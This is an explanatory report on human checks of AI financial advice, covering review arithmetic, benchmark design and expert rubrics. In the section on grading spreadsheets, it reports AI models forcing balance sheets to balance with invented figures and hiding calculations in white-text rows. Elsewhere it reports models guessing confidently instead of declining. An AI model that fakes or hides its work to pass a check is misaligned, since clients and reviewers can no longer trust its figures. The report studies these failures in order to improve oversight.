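# Human oversight of AI financial advice: which expert checks in development, testing and validation improve it

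## How an AI financial adviser is built and where people can check it

An AI financial adviser is software that produces a financial recommendation for a client, such as which funds to buy, how much to save or whether to take out a loan. Some of these systems apply fixed rules, some use statistical forecasts, and the newest write out their advice in ordinary sentences. Firms that offer them often promise a "human in the loop", and regulators often expect one. The phrase means a person who can change how the system works or the advice it produces, at any stage. A financial planner who decides which questions clients must answer and an employee who approves each recommendation before it goes out are both in the loop, but they see different things and can correct different mistakes.

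A 58-year-old in Britain with £50,000 in savings and £10,000 of credit card debt at 24% a year might hope to retire at 67 and ask where to invest. A competent planner would start with the debt, because it costs about £2,400 a year in interest, while £10,000 in a fund that grows by 5% a year earns £500. Whether an AI adviser takes the debt into account depends largely on choices people made long before this client used it.

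### Three kinds of AI adviser

The simplest kind is the rule-based robo-adviser. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2017), describes robo-advisers as registered investment advisers that use algorithms to give advice online, often with limited human interaction. The client fills in a questionnaire about age, income, goals and attitude to loss. The software turns the answers into a score and uses it to select one of several portfolios that the firm's investment staff designed beforehand. For the 58-year-old, it might select 45% stocks and 55% bonds, with a list of funds. The same answers always lead to the same portfolio, and anyone with access to the rule can see why.

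To build a predictive model, developers collect past cases, such as borrowers and whether they repaid, and run a program that finds the combination of facts that best predicts the outcome. This step is called "training", and it replaces writing the rule by hand. The trained model outputs a number, such as a 7% chance that the client will miss payments on a loan that consolidates the card debt. Someone still has to decide what the firm should do about a 7% chance, usually by setting a threshold.

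A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then trained further to respond usefully to requests. It produces prose, and figures if the firm requires them. Turning a general-purpose model into an adviser can take very little work. *InvestorNerd* (2026) passes a client's completed questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with written instructions (the "prompt") to act as an expert planner and produce a full plan. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) used a stricter format, in which the model received a client profile and a menu of 20 investment products and had to return a selection, percentages that add up to 100, and a rationale. Firms can also combine a language model with fixed rules, so that the model handles the conversation and the rules do the calculations.

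The usual standard for judging any of them is suitability, the fit between a recommendation and the client's goals, finances, knowledge and tolerance for loss. Ross and Lo stress the difference between willingness to take risk, which a client can state, and capacity for risk, which depends on resources, the time available and how soon the client will need cash. The 58-year-old may sincerely say that falling markets are no worry, but nine years to retirement and a debt at 24% still limit the loss this household can absorb.

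Language models give the most weight to a client's willingness to take risk. Ross and Lo ran 1,000 invented client profiles through four OpenAI models, then fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to find which client facts best predicted the advice. For the recommended share in stocks, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the newer GPT-5.4. Any single recommendation could look sensible, and the pattern appeared only across many clients, so a person who reads recommendations one at a time is unlikely to find it.

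### The stages at which a person can act

Development review, the expert work done before launch, begins with the specification. People decide which questions the client must answer, which products the software may recommend, and which formulas and rules it applies, such as that a client should clear any debt above 10% interest before investing. If the software uses a language model, they also write the prompt. Next they choose which past cases, tax tables and product documents to use as data, and which years and kinds of client the cases should cover.

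The next stage is training. Few advice firms would build a language model from scratch, but a firm can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Planners might write sample answers to several thousand client questions, or rank the system's drafts from best to worst, so that its later answers are closer to the ones they wrote or ranked highest.

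Someone then has to write the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method, and the 58-year-old's question could be one of those tasks. Free-text answers usually need a rubric, a list of marking criteria that often carry points. The criteria here could include whether the answer mentions the card debt and whether it compares 24% with a realistic return. The scoring rule matters as much as the criteria. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and a model earns credit for a task only if it meets every one that applies. In the September 2026 results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), the best model earned credit on 33% of tasks, and the same answers would have scored higher if partial credit were allowed.

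Once the rubric is written, experts can grade answers against it, or the firm can use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Automated graders get through thousands of answers cheaply, but they do not always agree with people. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 advice scenarios and asked graders to imagine deleting every comforting sentence from a reply, then judge whether useful help remained. On 191 replies, the average score of two outside raters agreed closely with Ariel and Laban's own (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement between the outside raters and two automated graders was only 0.49. A firm that relies on automated grades therefore needs to calibrate them by having experts grade some of the same answers and correcting for the difference.

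Validation is the job of people who did not build the system and have the authority to stop its release. They rerun calculations, test the system with unusual client cases and sometimes deliberately attack it. The launch decision comes next, and approval can include limits. For example, a committee could allow the software for savings questions but bar it for anyone in debt. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) suggests that a firm's risk or technology staff test a model's accuracy on historical data, and check for bias and leaks of confidential information, before any financial professional relies on it.

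After launch, one check is recommendation review, in which a person looks at each recommendation before the client receives it and may change it. Replacing the AI's recommendation with another is called an override. In Debevoise's version, a professional checks facts against primary sources and records an independent rationale, and a second person signs off in sensitive cases. Debevoise concedes that the time available for a profitable trade may be too short for such a review. It also proposes sampling, in which compliance staff periodically read a selection of past recommendations and look for odd patterns, such as many accounts buying shares in small technology companies at once. Sampling happens too late to change the advice those clients received, but it lets staff compare clients, which a reviewer who sees only one client's file cannot do.

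### Four mistakes, and who could catch them

If the questionnaire doesn't ask about debt, the robo-adviser spreads the whole £50,000 across stocks and bonds, and it follows its own rule correctly in doing so. The omission is easiest to catch at specification, where a planner who has worked with real clients would probably notice it at once. Test writers can also catch it, but only if they invent clients from experience, because test cases made by filling in the existing questionnaire reproduce the gap. A recommendation reviewer sees a reasonable portfolio beside a profile with no debts, and would have to call the client to learn more. The problem is not new. *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (InvestmentNews, 2017) reported that the regulator had asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gathered enough information.

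An outdated tax limit comes from the data. Britain's individual savings account, or ISA, shelters up to £20,000 a year from tax. If the software still holds a lower figure from an earlier year, it will direct some of this client's money into a taxable account unnecessarily. Whoever maintains the data can prevent this by using a dated source and checking the limit every year. A benchmark may miss the error, because an answer key from the same earlier year would mark the old limit as correct. Recommendation review works well here because a reviewer who knows the current allowance can spot the error quickly. With language models, the wrong figure can also come from the client. When the consumer group Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the mistake.

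The error in the fee formula is harder to see. Suppose the client pays off the cards and invests the remaining £40,000 in a fund that charges 0.75% of the balance every year, but the programmer's formula subtracts the charge only once. With growth of 5% a year before fees, the correct value after nine years is about £58,000, but the software shows about £61,600. That figure looks plausible, and a reviewer with twenty files to clear will not recompute it. A test case with a hand-calculated answer would expose the error, as would a validator who built the calculation separately. Correcting the formula once then fixes the error for every client.

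Finally, the client asks a language model what the £40,000 will be worth at age 67 and gets a single figure with no range. Or the client asks about a detail of pension law that the model has not reliably learned and gets a guess stated as fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law and health, measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it failed to get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

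Several people could reduce this overconfidence. One is the prompt writer, since InvestorNerd's instructions include the line "No vague language", which may well encourage firmer wording than the evidence allows. Planners who write training examples can include some in which the right reply is that the answer is uncertain. Rubric writers can deduct points for unsupported certainty, since a rubric that only rewards correct answers doesn't penalize guessing. A recommendation reviewer can delete the sentence if something prompts them to doubt it.

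### Four meanings of "improves"

The claim that a human check improves financial advice can mean that the facts and forecasts become more accurate, that the advice becomes more suitable, that seriously harmful recommendations, such as borrowing against a home to buy shares, become rarer, or that more clients act on good advice.

These can improve independently. Repairing the fee formula gives the 58-year-old a correct projection of a portfolio that still ignores the card debt, so the advice becomes more accurate but no more suitable. Adding a question about debt instead makes the advice more suitable but leaves the projection wrong. A rule that blocks a few dangerous recommendations might save a handful of clients from ruin while barely changing the average benchmark score. And a correct plan to clear the cards doesn't help a client who finds it confusing and puts it off, though a plainer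 explanation of the same plan could get the client to act.

Some of the replies that Ariel and Laban collected were accurate but not useful. A chatbot might truthfully tell the 58-year-old that money worries are common and that it is never too late to start, but never address the cards. In scenarios where a hard fact ruled out the obvious answer, between 0% and 38% of replies offered comfort instead of help, depending on the model. A grader who checked only for false statements would have passed many of these replies.

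Steadier advice is not always more suitable either. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from 800 American households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In the wider survey, 41% of households had changed their answer. The researchers gave each of seven recent language models the same household twice, changing only that answer, and the recommended share in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. Running an identical prompt twice moved it by about 4 points at most.

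They then tried three repairs that a developer could make at the specification stage. The first, a warning in the prompt that answers to the risk question are unreliable, reduced the swing for most models. But it also raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for people who had said they would take no financial risk, which made the advice worse for those who meant it. The second repair added the client's answers to three more questions about everyday investments. This made the advice more cautious, but for most models it did not make it detectably steadier relative to how much the advice differed between clients. The third was to ask the client a clarifying question. When a household's answer had shifted by one level and the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded fully when the client confirmed that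 the change was deliberate. The researchers scripted the clients' replies to be unambiguous, so real conversations would probably show a smaller gain. They also measured only how far the recommendation moved, not whether the steadier advice was right for the household, would have prevented any losses, or would have been followed.

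## When a human check adds accuracy: the arithmetic

Recommendation review can repair bad advice, but it can also replace good advice with something worse. Three rates determine which effect is larger. Call p the share of the AI adviser's recommendations that are wrong, s the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer repairs, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer spoils. Recommendation review then changes accuracy by

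p·s − (1 − p)·f

Here p·s is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer repairs, and (1 − p)·f is the share that the reviewer spoils. Replacing one unsuitable portfolio with another does not count as a repair, so s can be well below the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer notices.

Suppose an AI adviser makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong ones adds 25 correct recommendations. If the reviewer also makes 3% of the 950 right ones wrong, that removes 28 or 29, and clients get slightly worse advice than without review. If that share is only 1%, review adds about 15 correct recommendations overall. Review breaks even when f = p·s/(1 − p), where f is the share of right recommendations the reviewer makes wrong, p is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, and s is the share of those the reviewer corrects.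 In this example, review lowers accuracy if f is above 2.6%.

A weaker system leaves much more room for clumsy reviewing. The table keeps s at 50% and changes only the AI's error rate.

| AI error rate (p) | Wrong per 1,000 | Repaired | Right per 1,000 | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 270 | 135 | 730 | 18.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more good recommendations to change by mistake. A reviewer who clearly improved accuracy in 2024 can therefore lower it in 2026, even if their skill hasn't declined.

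Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this pattern in fact-checking. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. In a 2026 revision, they used these responses to predict results for other models. Compared with using the AI alone, letting people decide every case would raise accuracy slightly with GPT-4o, from 73.3% to 74.1%, but lower it with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, from 86.4% to 83.0%. They did not run a new experiment with Sol, and their participants were members of the public, so a trained planner might do better.

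Medical studies have measured all three rates directly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiled seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Its counts show that 12 radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because the AI was wrong only 20% of the time, the radiologists were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The 21 endoscopists looking at growths in the bowel corrected only 42% of their AI's errors, but they were 7 points more accurate than the AI alone. They spoiled just 5.5% of its right answers, and they had more errors to correct because it was wrong 27% of the time.

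Campagner and colleagues also prove that if the clinician never changes a diagnosis the AI agrees with, the pair can be more accurate than the AI alone only when the clinician's overrides are right more often than wrong. In four of the seven studies, the overrides were wrong more often than right, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Results from other fields are mixed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), child-welfare hotline staff followed wrong risk scores less often than right ones. But in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate reached only 76% accuracy.

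### One repair, many recommendations

Development review can correct an error for every client it affects. Suppose a flaw, such as the faulty fee formula, gives wrong advice to 2% of clients at a firm that makes 100,000 recommendations a year. Reviewers who repair half of the errors must read 100,000 files to correct 1,000 recommendations, and another 1,000 clients still get bad advice. A developer who finds and fixes the flaw prevents all 2,000 errors, and the next year's as well.

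A bad repair spreads just as widely. For example, a warning that Bakshi and colleagues added to a prompt pushed people who wanted no risk into stocks. Repairs to a language model are also less certain than repairs to a fixed rule. A corrected fee formula gives the right answer every time, but a new instruction in a prompt only makes the right answer more likely, so the developer has to test the system again after each change.

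### How much a clean test proves

A developer can fix a flaw only after someone finds it. If a flaw affects a share q of clients, the chance that n randomly chosen test clients include at least one affected client is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a flaw that affects 2% of clients, the chance with 100 test clients is 87%. For one that affects 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, although a firm with a million clients would be giving bad advice to 1,000 of them.

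These figures also hold only if graders recognize the error whenever it appears. If they spot it only half the time, the chance that 100 random tests expose the 2% flaw drops from 87% to 63%.

A firm that runs 300 tests with no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 straight passes would happen only about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Even after passing all 300 tests, a firm with 100,000 clients could still give nearly 1,000 of them bad recommendations.

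The rule also requires that the tests be independent and that the test clients resemble the ones the firm will serve. Testing 300 versions of the same 58-year-old, with different names and slightly different savings, is closer to running one independent test than 300.

Experts can find rare flaws much faster by choosing where to look. Suppose 1% of clients have a pension from a job abroad, and the software mishandles a tenth of those pensions. The flaw then affects 0.1% of all clients. If a planner who knows that foreign pensions cause trouble writes 30 test clients who have one, there is a 96% chance that at least one will trigger the flaw. Random testing would need about 3,200 clients to have the same chance. But the planner's 30 cases are a poor guide to how often the system fails overall, because the planner picked them for their difficulty, so a firm also needs random tests to estimate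 the failure rate.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer's overall accuracy can be a poor estimate of s, because s depends only on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and people may find the same cases hard. In the bowel study, the endoscopists' own first diagnoses were right for 86% of the clips that the AI got right, but for only 52% of the clips that it got wrong. An estimate based on their overall accuracy, 77%, would have greatly overstated the share of the AI's errors that they could fix.

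*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though both rely partly on the same facts, and so counts those facts twice. When the overlap is small, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, until the AI becomes good enough to work by itself. When the overlap is large, the combination is never the best choice. Financial reviewers risk this mistake when they work from the same information as the software, such as a questionnaire that leaves out debt. The result is mathematical, covers one kind of mistake and does not measure how planners perform, but it suggests that a phone call to the client may add more than a second reading of the file.

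The reviewer must also be better than the AI at something. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi considered teams whose error rate on each kind of case lies between the person's and the algorithm's. They proved that such a team cannot be more accurate than its better member if that member is at least as accurate as the other on every kind of case. A planner who calculates less accurately than the software can still help by recognizing when a client has misunderstood a question, provided the planner leaves the calculations to the software.

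The evidence so far suggests that people and current models often don't differ in ways that make combining them more accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of real forecasting tasks, models' errors did not differ from people's in the way needed for a combination to beat both. Prompts designed to make the models err differently helped little. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that teams beat both of their members in only 30% of studies, and suggests that correlated errors are the likely reason.

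### What happens when errors become rare

A better AI can also reduce s, partly because it makes fewer errors and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Radiologists show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed more of these known cancers during normal work than in a laboratory session where cancer was common.

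The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial software had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught most of the false matches, but they missed 8.5% of those the software made at a lenient setting and 21% of those it still made at the strictest setting. The difference cannot be due to rarity, because each person saw the same number of false matches from each setting.

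When AI errors are rare, reviewers' loss of attention affects accuracy less than the shortage of errors to repair does. If financial reviewers missed errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, s would be 84% with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and the break-even f would be 9.3%. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, s would drop to 70% and the break-even f to 0.7%. If s had stayed at 84%, the break-even f would still have dropped to 0.85%, so greater vigilance would recover little of the decline. Among 1,000 recommendations with 10 errors, raising s from 70% to 84% repairs one or two more errors, while lowering f from 1% to 0.5% saves about five good recommendations.

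The pay needed to sustain careful checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarized in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They argue that a firm may sensibly prefer an AI with predictable weak spots, because staff then know where to look for errors.

### Reviewing only some recommendations

A firm can choose to review only some recommendations. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, suppose the firm can flag 100 that contain 30 of the errors. A reviewer who repairs half of the errors and spoils 3% of the good recommendations would make 15 repairs in the flagged group and spoil about two, for a net gain of 13. In the other 900, the same reviewer would repair 10 and spoil about 26. Reviewing all 1,000 would therefore spoil more recommendations than it repaired, and would take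 ten times as long as reviewing the flagged group.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of selective review. They sent a case to a person when GPT-4o's estimated probability that the statement was true was between 33% and 69%, and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they predict that the best selective policy would send 14% of cases to people and reach 86.7% accuracy, barely above the model's 86.4% alone. Selective review would still avoid the 3-point loss from having people decide every case.

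*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) adds a theoretical case for restraint. It shows that a fixed rule for combining two parties' probability estimates into one decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule nearly always follows the same party. This is true even if both parties' estimates are reliable on average. The result allows one safer arrangement, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. A reviewer who works this way will miss subtle mistakes but will rarely spoil good advice.

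Reviewing only flagged cases depends on the flags catching the errors, and an AI adviser that is confidently wrong will not flag its own mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. An advice firm that reviews only flagged recommendations should therefore have someone read a random sample of the rest.

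### When errors differ in cost

So far every error has counted the same, but a fund with slightly high fees and a loan that costs a client their home are very different mistakes. Let L be the average loss that a repair prevents, D the average loss that a spoiled recommendation causes, and k the cost of one review. The value of reviewing a recommendation is then

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·D − k

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a simple case in which the checker introduces no errors. Checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up 10 hours, so a full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. That threshold assumes the checker catches every error. If the checker caught only half, the threshold would be 9%.

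A rare disaster changes the answer much more. Suppose that 49 of the 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations cost the client £200 each, and one, advice to borrow against a home to buy shares, costs £50,000. The reviewer repairs half of each kind on average, which prevents losses of £4,900 from ordinary errors and £25,000 from the disaster. The reviewer also spoils 3% of the good recommendations, which costs £5,700 at £200 each. Review therefore leaves three or four more recommendations wrong but saves clients about £24,200, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about £24 per file. An average accuracy score would not show this benefit. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, similarly notes that rare missed faults can seriously harm patients with little effect on overall accuracy.

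The conclusion depends heavily on how often the reviewer catches the disaster. If they catch it one time in ten instead of one time in two, the saving falls from £24,200 to £4,200, or about £4 per file. The reviewer can also cause disasters. If one in a hundred of the recommendations they spoil were ruinous, review would cost about £14,000 more.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a way to choose which fraud-detection cases people should review when some errors cost more than others and each analyst can handle a limited number of cases. The method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives tested, though the nine analysts were simulated. An advice firm could start with a much simpler rule that a person reviews every recommendation to borrow against a home. If ten of the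 1,000 recommendations involved such borrowing and each review cost £20, the firm would spend £200 instead of the £20,000 needed to review them all, and still prevent the same expected loss of £25,000.

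## Experts who write the test questions and marking criteria

Whether a test exposes a flaw depends on who chose the cases and wrote the marking criteria. A firm can ask experts to write every test, to write general guidance that software applies to each test, or to check tests that a language model has drafted. Recent finance benchmarks have used all three approaches, and some measured what the experts contributed. Most cover company analysis and investment research, not advice to individuals, so an advice firm has to apply their findings with some care.

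### How experts build a finance benchmark

For *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a former investment banker and an AI data specialist developed 25 test tasks. Each asks for a complete financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a company's finances, to support a decision such as whether to buy the games company Electronic Arts partly with borrowed money. The instructions fix the price, the loan terms and the permitted sources so that two competent analysts would produce comparable spreadsheets. Each of the five types of task took about 27.5 hours to design, and a team of finance professionals then checked the tasks for clarity and correctness. An experienced finance professional still underestimated the time needed to complete them, expecting an average of 12.5 hours per task, while the people who later attempted ten of them took an average of 18.3 hours.

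Graders then need a reference answer to compare responses with. For calculations, a program can produce it. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses templates, which are questions with blanks for the investor's name, the amount, the interest rate and the number of years. A short program fills in the blanks at random and calculates the correct result of every step. One template can therefore produce thousands of different questions, each with a correct answer, provided that its formula is right.

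Someone must also decide how close to the reference an answer has to be. Xie and colleagues accept any figure within 5%, because auditors often treat smaller differences as immaterial. This tolerance can hide real mistakes. The faulty fee formula, which subtracts an annual charge only once, overstates the 58-year-old's savings by 6.2% after nine years, so the answer would be marked wrong. If the client were retiring in seven years, the same formula would produce a 4.6% error and the answer would be accepted.

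Many financial questions have no single correct figure, and for these the experts write a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, an analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each aspect of quality, and an atomic rubric breaks the judgment into small questions that a grader can answer yes or no. In an atomic rubric for the 58-year-old's question, the criteria might look like this:

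| The answer... | Points |
|---|---|
| recommends paying off the card debt before investing | +10 |
| states that the debt costs about £2,400 a year in interest | +5 |
| recommends keeping some savings for emergencies | +5 |
| presents a single projected value at age 67 as certain | −8 |
| recommends borrowing more in order to invest | −10 |

A common way to score an answer is to add up the points, positive and negative, for every criterion it meets and divide by the total of the positive points, here 20. Suppose one answer tells the client to clear the cards, gives the £2,400 figure and promises that the remaining £40,000 will grow to £58,000. It scores 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points, or 35%. Another answer sets aside an emergency fund and spreads the rest across sensible low-cost funds but doesn't mention the cards. It scores 5 points, or 25%. The second answer could have scored close to full marks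 on a rubric written by someone with no planning experience, who might have rewarded low fees, variety and a mix of funds suited to nine years.

Krumdick and colleagues used graduated scores instead. For the loans in the Electronic Arts purchase, a spreadsheet earns 25 points if every amount and term is correct, 15 if one term is wrong, 5 if several are, and none if the structure of the debt is wrong. The finance professional who designed the rubrics deducted more for mistakes that would take a colleague longer to repair. Each rubric also starts with a pass-or-fail condition, so a spreadsheet built on the wrong year's accounts scores zero. An advice firm could automatically fail a recommendation to borrow against a home to buy shares, so that a high average score would not hide such a dangerous error.

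In this benchmark, both the AI models and the professionals could read the rubric while they worked. That makes sense for testing whether they can build a spreadsheet to a given standard, but it would invalidate a test of the 58-year-old's case, because a system that reads "recommends paying off the card debt" in the rubric no longer has to notice the debt on its own.

### How far professionals agree

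*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest public set of expert-written finance rubrics. The team recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. Those who wrote finance questions needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The finance half has 600 questions and 10,264 criteria, with a median of 16 per question. About a quarter of the finance questions are written from a non-expert user's standpoint, so this benchmark is somewhat closer to personal advice than the others.

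Each criterion had to be correct, test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information a grader needed. Together the criteria had to cover everything in an ideal answer without penalizing the same mistake twice. To make the points more consistent, writers chose one of six levels of importance for each criterion before giving it between −10 and +10 points. A second expert then reviewed and edited the work, software checked it against the rules, and staff read a random sample.

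Some criteria still fit the rules poorly. One sample question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. A criterion worth the full 10 points requires the answer to name all four steps on a list, so an answer that names three earns no points for them. This seems to conflict with the rule that each criterion should test only one thing.

At the end, independent experts judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and approved 93.9% of them. At that rate, a rubric of median length contains about one criterion that another expert would reject. The experts judged only the criteria already written, so the approval rate is weak evidence that the rubrics were complete. Every criterion in a rubric for the 58-year-old could be approved even if none of them mentioned debt.

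Agreement was lower when the experts applied the rubrics. For 101 tasks, two experts each decided which criteria the answers of two AI models had met. Their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The better automated graders agreed with the experts about equally well, at 0.60. Detailed yes-or-no criteria evidently leave room for interpretation, even among qualified experts. Akyürek and colleagues did not compare these rubrics with ones written by non-experts or language models, so their study does not show how much better expert rubrics are than these cheaper alternatives.

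### What a detailed rubric adds to automated grading

Krumdick and colleagues did make such a comparison. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade spreadsheets built by AI models, and compared its grades with those of human graders. In one condition, the model had only a general guideline, written by someone without financial expertise, for giving a single score from 0 to 100. The guideline described what each range of scores meant and listed the data, completeness, formulas and presentation as things to consider. In the other condition, the model worked through the expert's rubric one category at a time. The correlation with the human grades was 0.20 with the guideline and 0.63 with the rubric.

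This is the most direct evidence that an expert's marking criteria improve a test, but the two conditions differed in more than expertise. The expert's rubric was also far longer and required the grader to make many small judgments instead of one large one. Much of the gain might have come from this added detail rather than from expertise. Separating the two effects would take at least one more condition, such as a non-expert's rubric of the same length.

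The sample was also small. People graded two AI models' work on ten tasks, or 20 spreadsheets in all. With 20 pairs of grades, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.26 to 0.84 for a correlation of 0.63, and roughly −0.26 to 0.59 for a correlation of 0.20. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but its size is very uncertain.

The mistakes in the spreadsheets give some reason to think that expertise mattered as well as length. Some balance sheets balanced only because the AI model had inserted implausible, invented figures. In another case, a model built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text, to imitate what a standard spreadsheet function does in one step. A grader using the non-expert's guideline had to judge whether the formulas worked, and could easily answer yes in both cases. The expert's rubric for company purchases awards up to 30 points for transparent calculations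 and specifically rules out hidden figures and forced balances, which a person who has had to check a colleague's spreadsheet knows to look for.

The "expert grades" in this comparison came mostly from trained financial data annotators. They had finance degrees and two or three years' experience, but had mainly worked with templates and seldom built such spreadsheets from scratch. A finance analyst guided them and checked their scores. Their grades correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965, though this is probably partly due to the guidance. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether another person could check and maintain the spreadsheet, which is a matter of professional judgment, and seldom about the numbers.

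Even with the full rubric, the automated grader scored answers too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, while the human graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they marked. These averages cover different sets of tasks, but the automated grader also overrated the AI models' work when both had marked it. A good rubric can therefore help an automated grader rank answers correctly and still leave its scores too high to determine which answers pass, so firms also need to calibrate the grader against expert grades.

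### Experts who set the standard once

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time, and the rubrics go out of date when tax limits or company accounts change. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work in *FinAutoRubric* by having experts write general guidance that language models then apply to each question. The guidance includes ten principles of investment research. One requires every comparison to use the same period and definition, and another forbids using information from after the question's date.

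Language models used these principles and a pool of questions from analysts to draft a "task bank" of 200 types of task with 1,224 general criteria. The experts screened this draft for problems and removed duplicate or unnecessary tasks.

For each new question, one language model identifies the type of task, researches the correct figures and drafts a rubric. A second model, from a different developer, reopens every source and recalculates every figure, and the first model corrects any errors the second finds. The second model then reviews how the whole rubric divides its points. One question, for example, asked for two ratios of the retailer QVC's debt to its earnings. The draft gave 25 of the 100 points to each ratio and another 25 to the earnings figure, which was only an input. The review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the earnings figure to 15. Ordinary code enforces fixed rules,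 such as that more than half the points must go to the results the question asks for, and sends any rubric that fails to a person.

Lee and colleagues compared these rubrics with expert ones on three public benchmarks. One of them, FrontierFinance by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that has 25 spreadsheet tasks. Three language models scored the same eight answers to each question using both kinds of rubric. The table also gives the best result on each measure from five simpler methods of generating rubrics.

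| | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance (Zhang) | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement, FinAutoRubric | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Rank agreement, best simpler method | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Average error in points, FinAutoRubric | 19.0 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Average error in points, best simpler method | 26.1 | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| Coverage, FinAutoRubric | 61% | 41% | 81% |
| Coverage, best simpler method | 33% | 33% | 46% |

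Rank agreement measures whether the two rubrics put the answers in the same order. A value of 0.62 means that, ignoring ties, they rank the two answers in the same order in about 81% of pairs. The average error is the average gap between the two rubrics' scores for the same answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of the expert's criteria that the generated rubric also contains with the same expected value.

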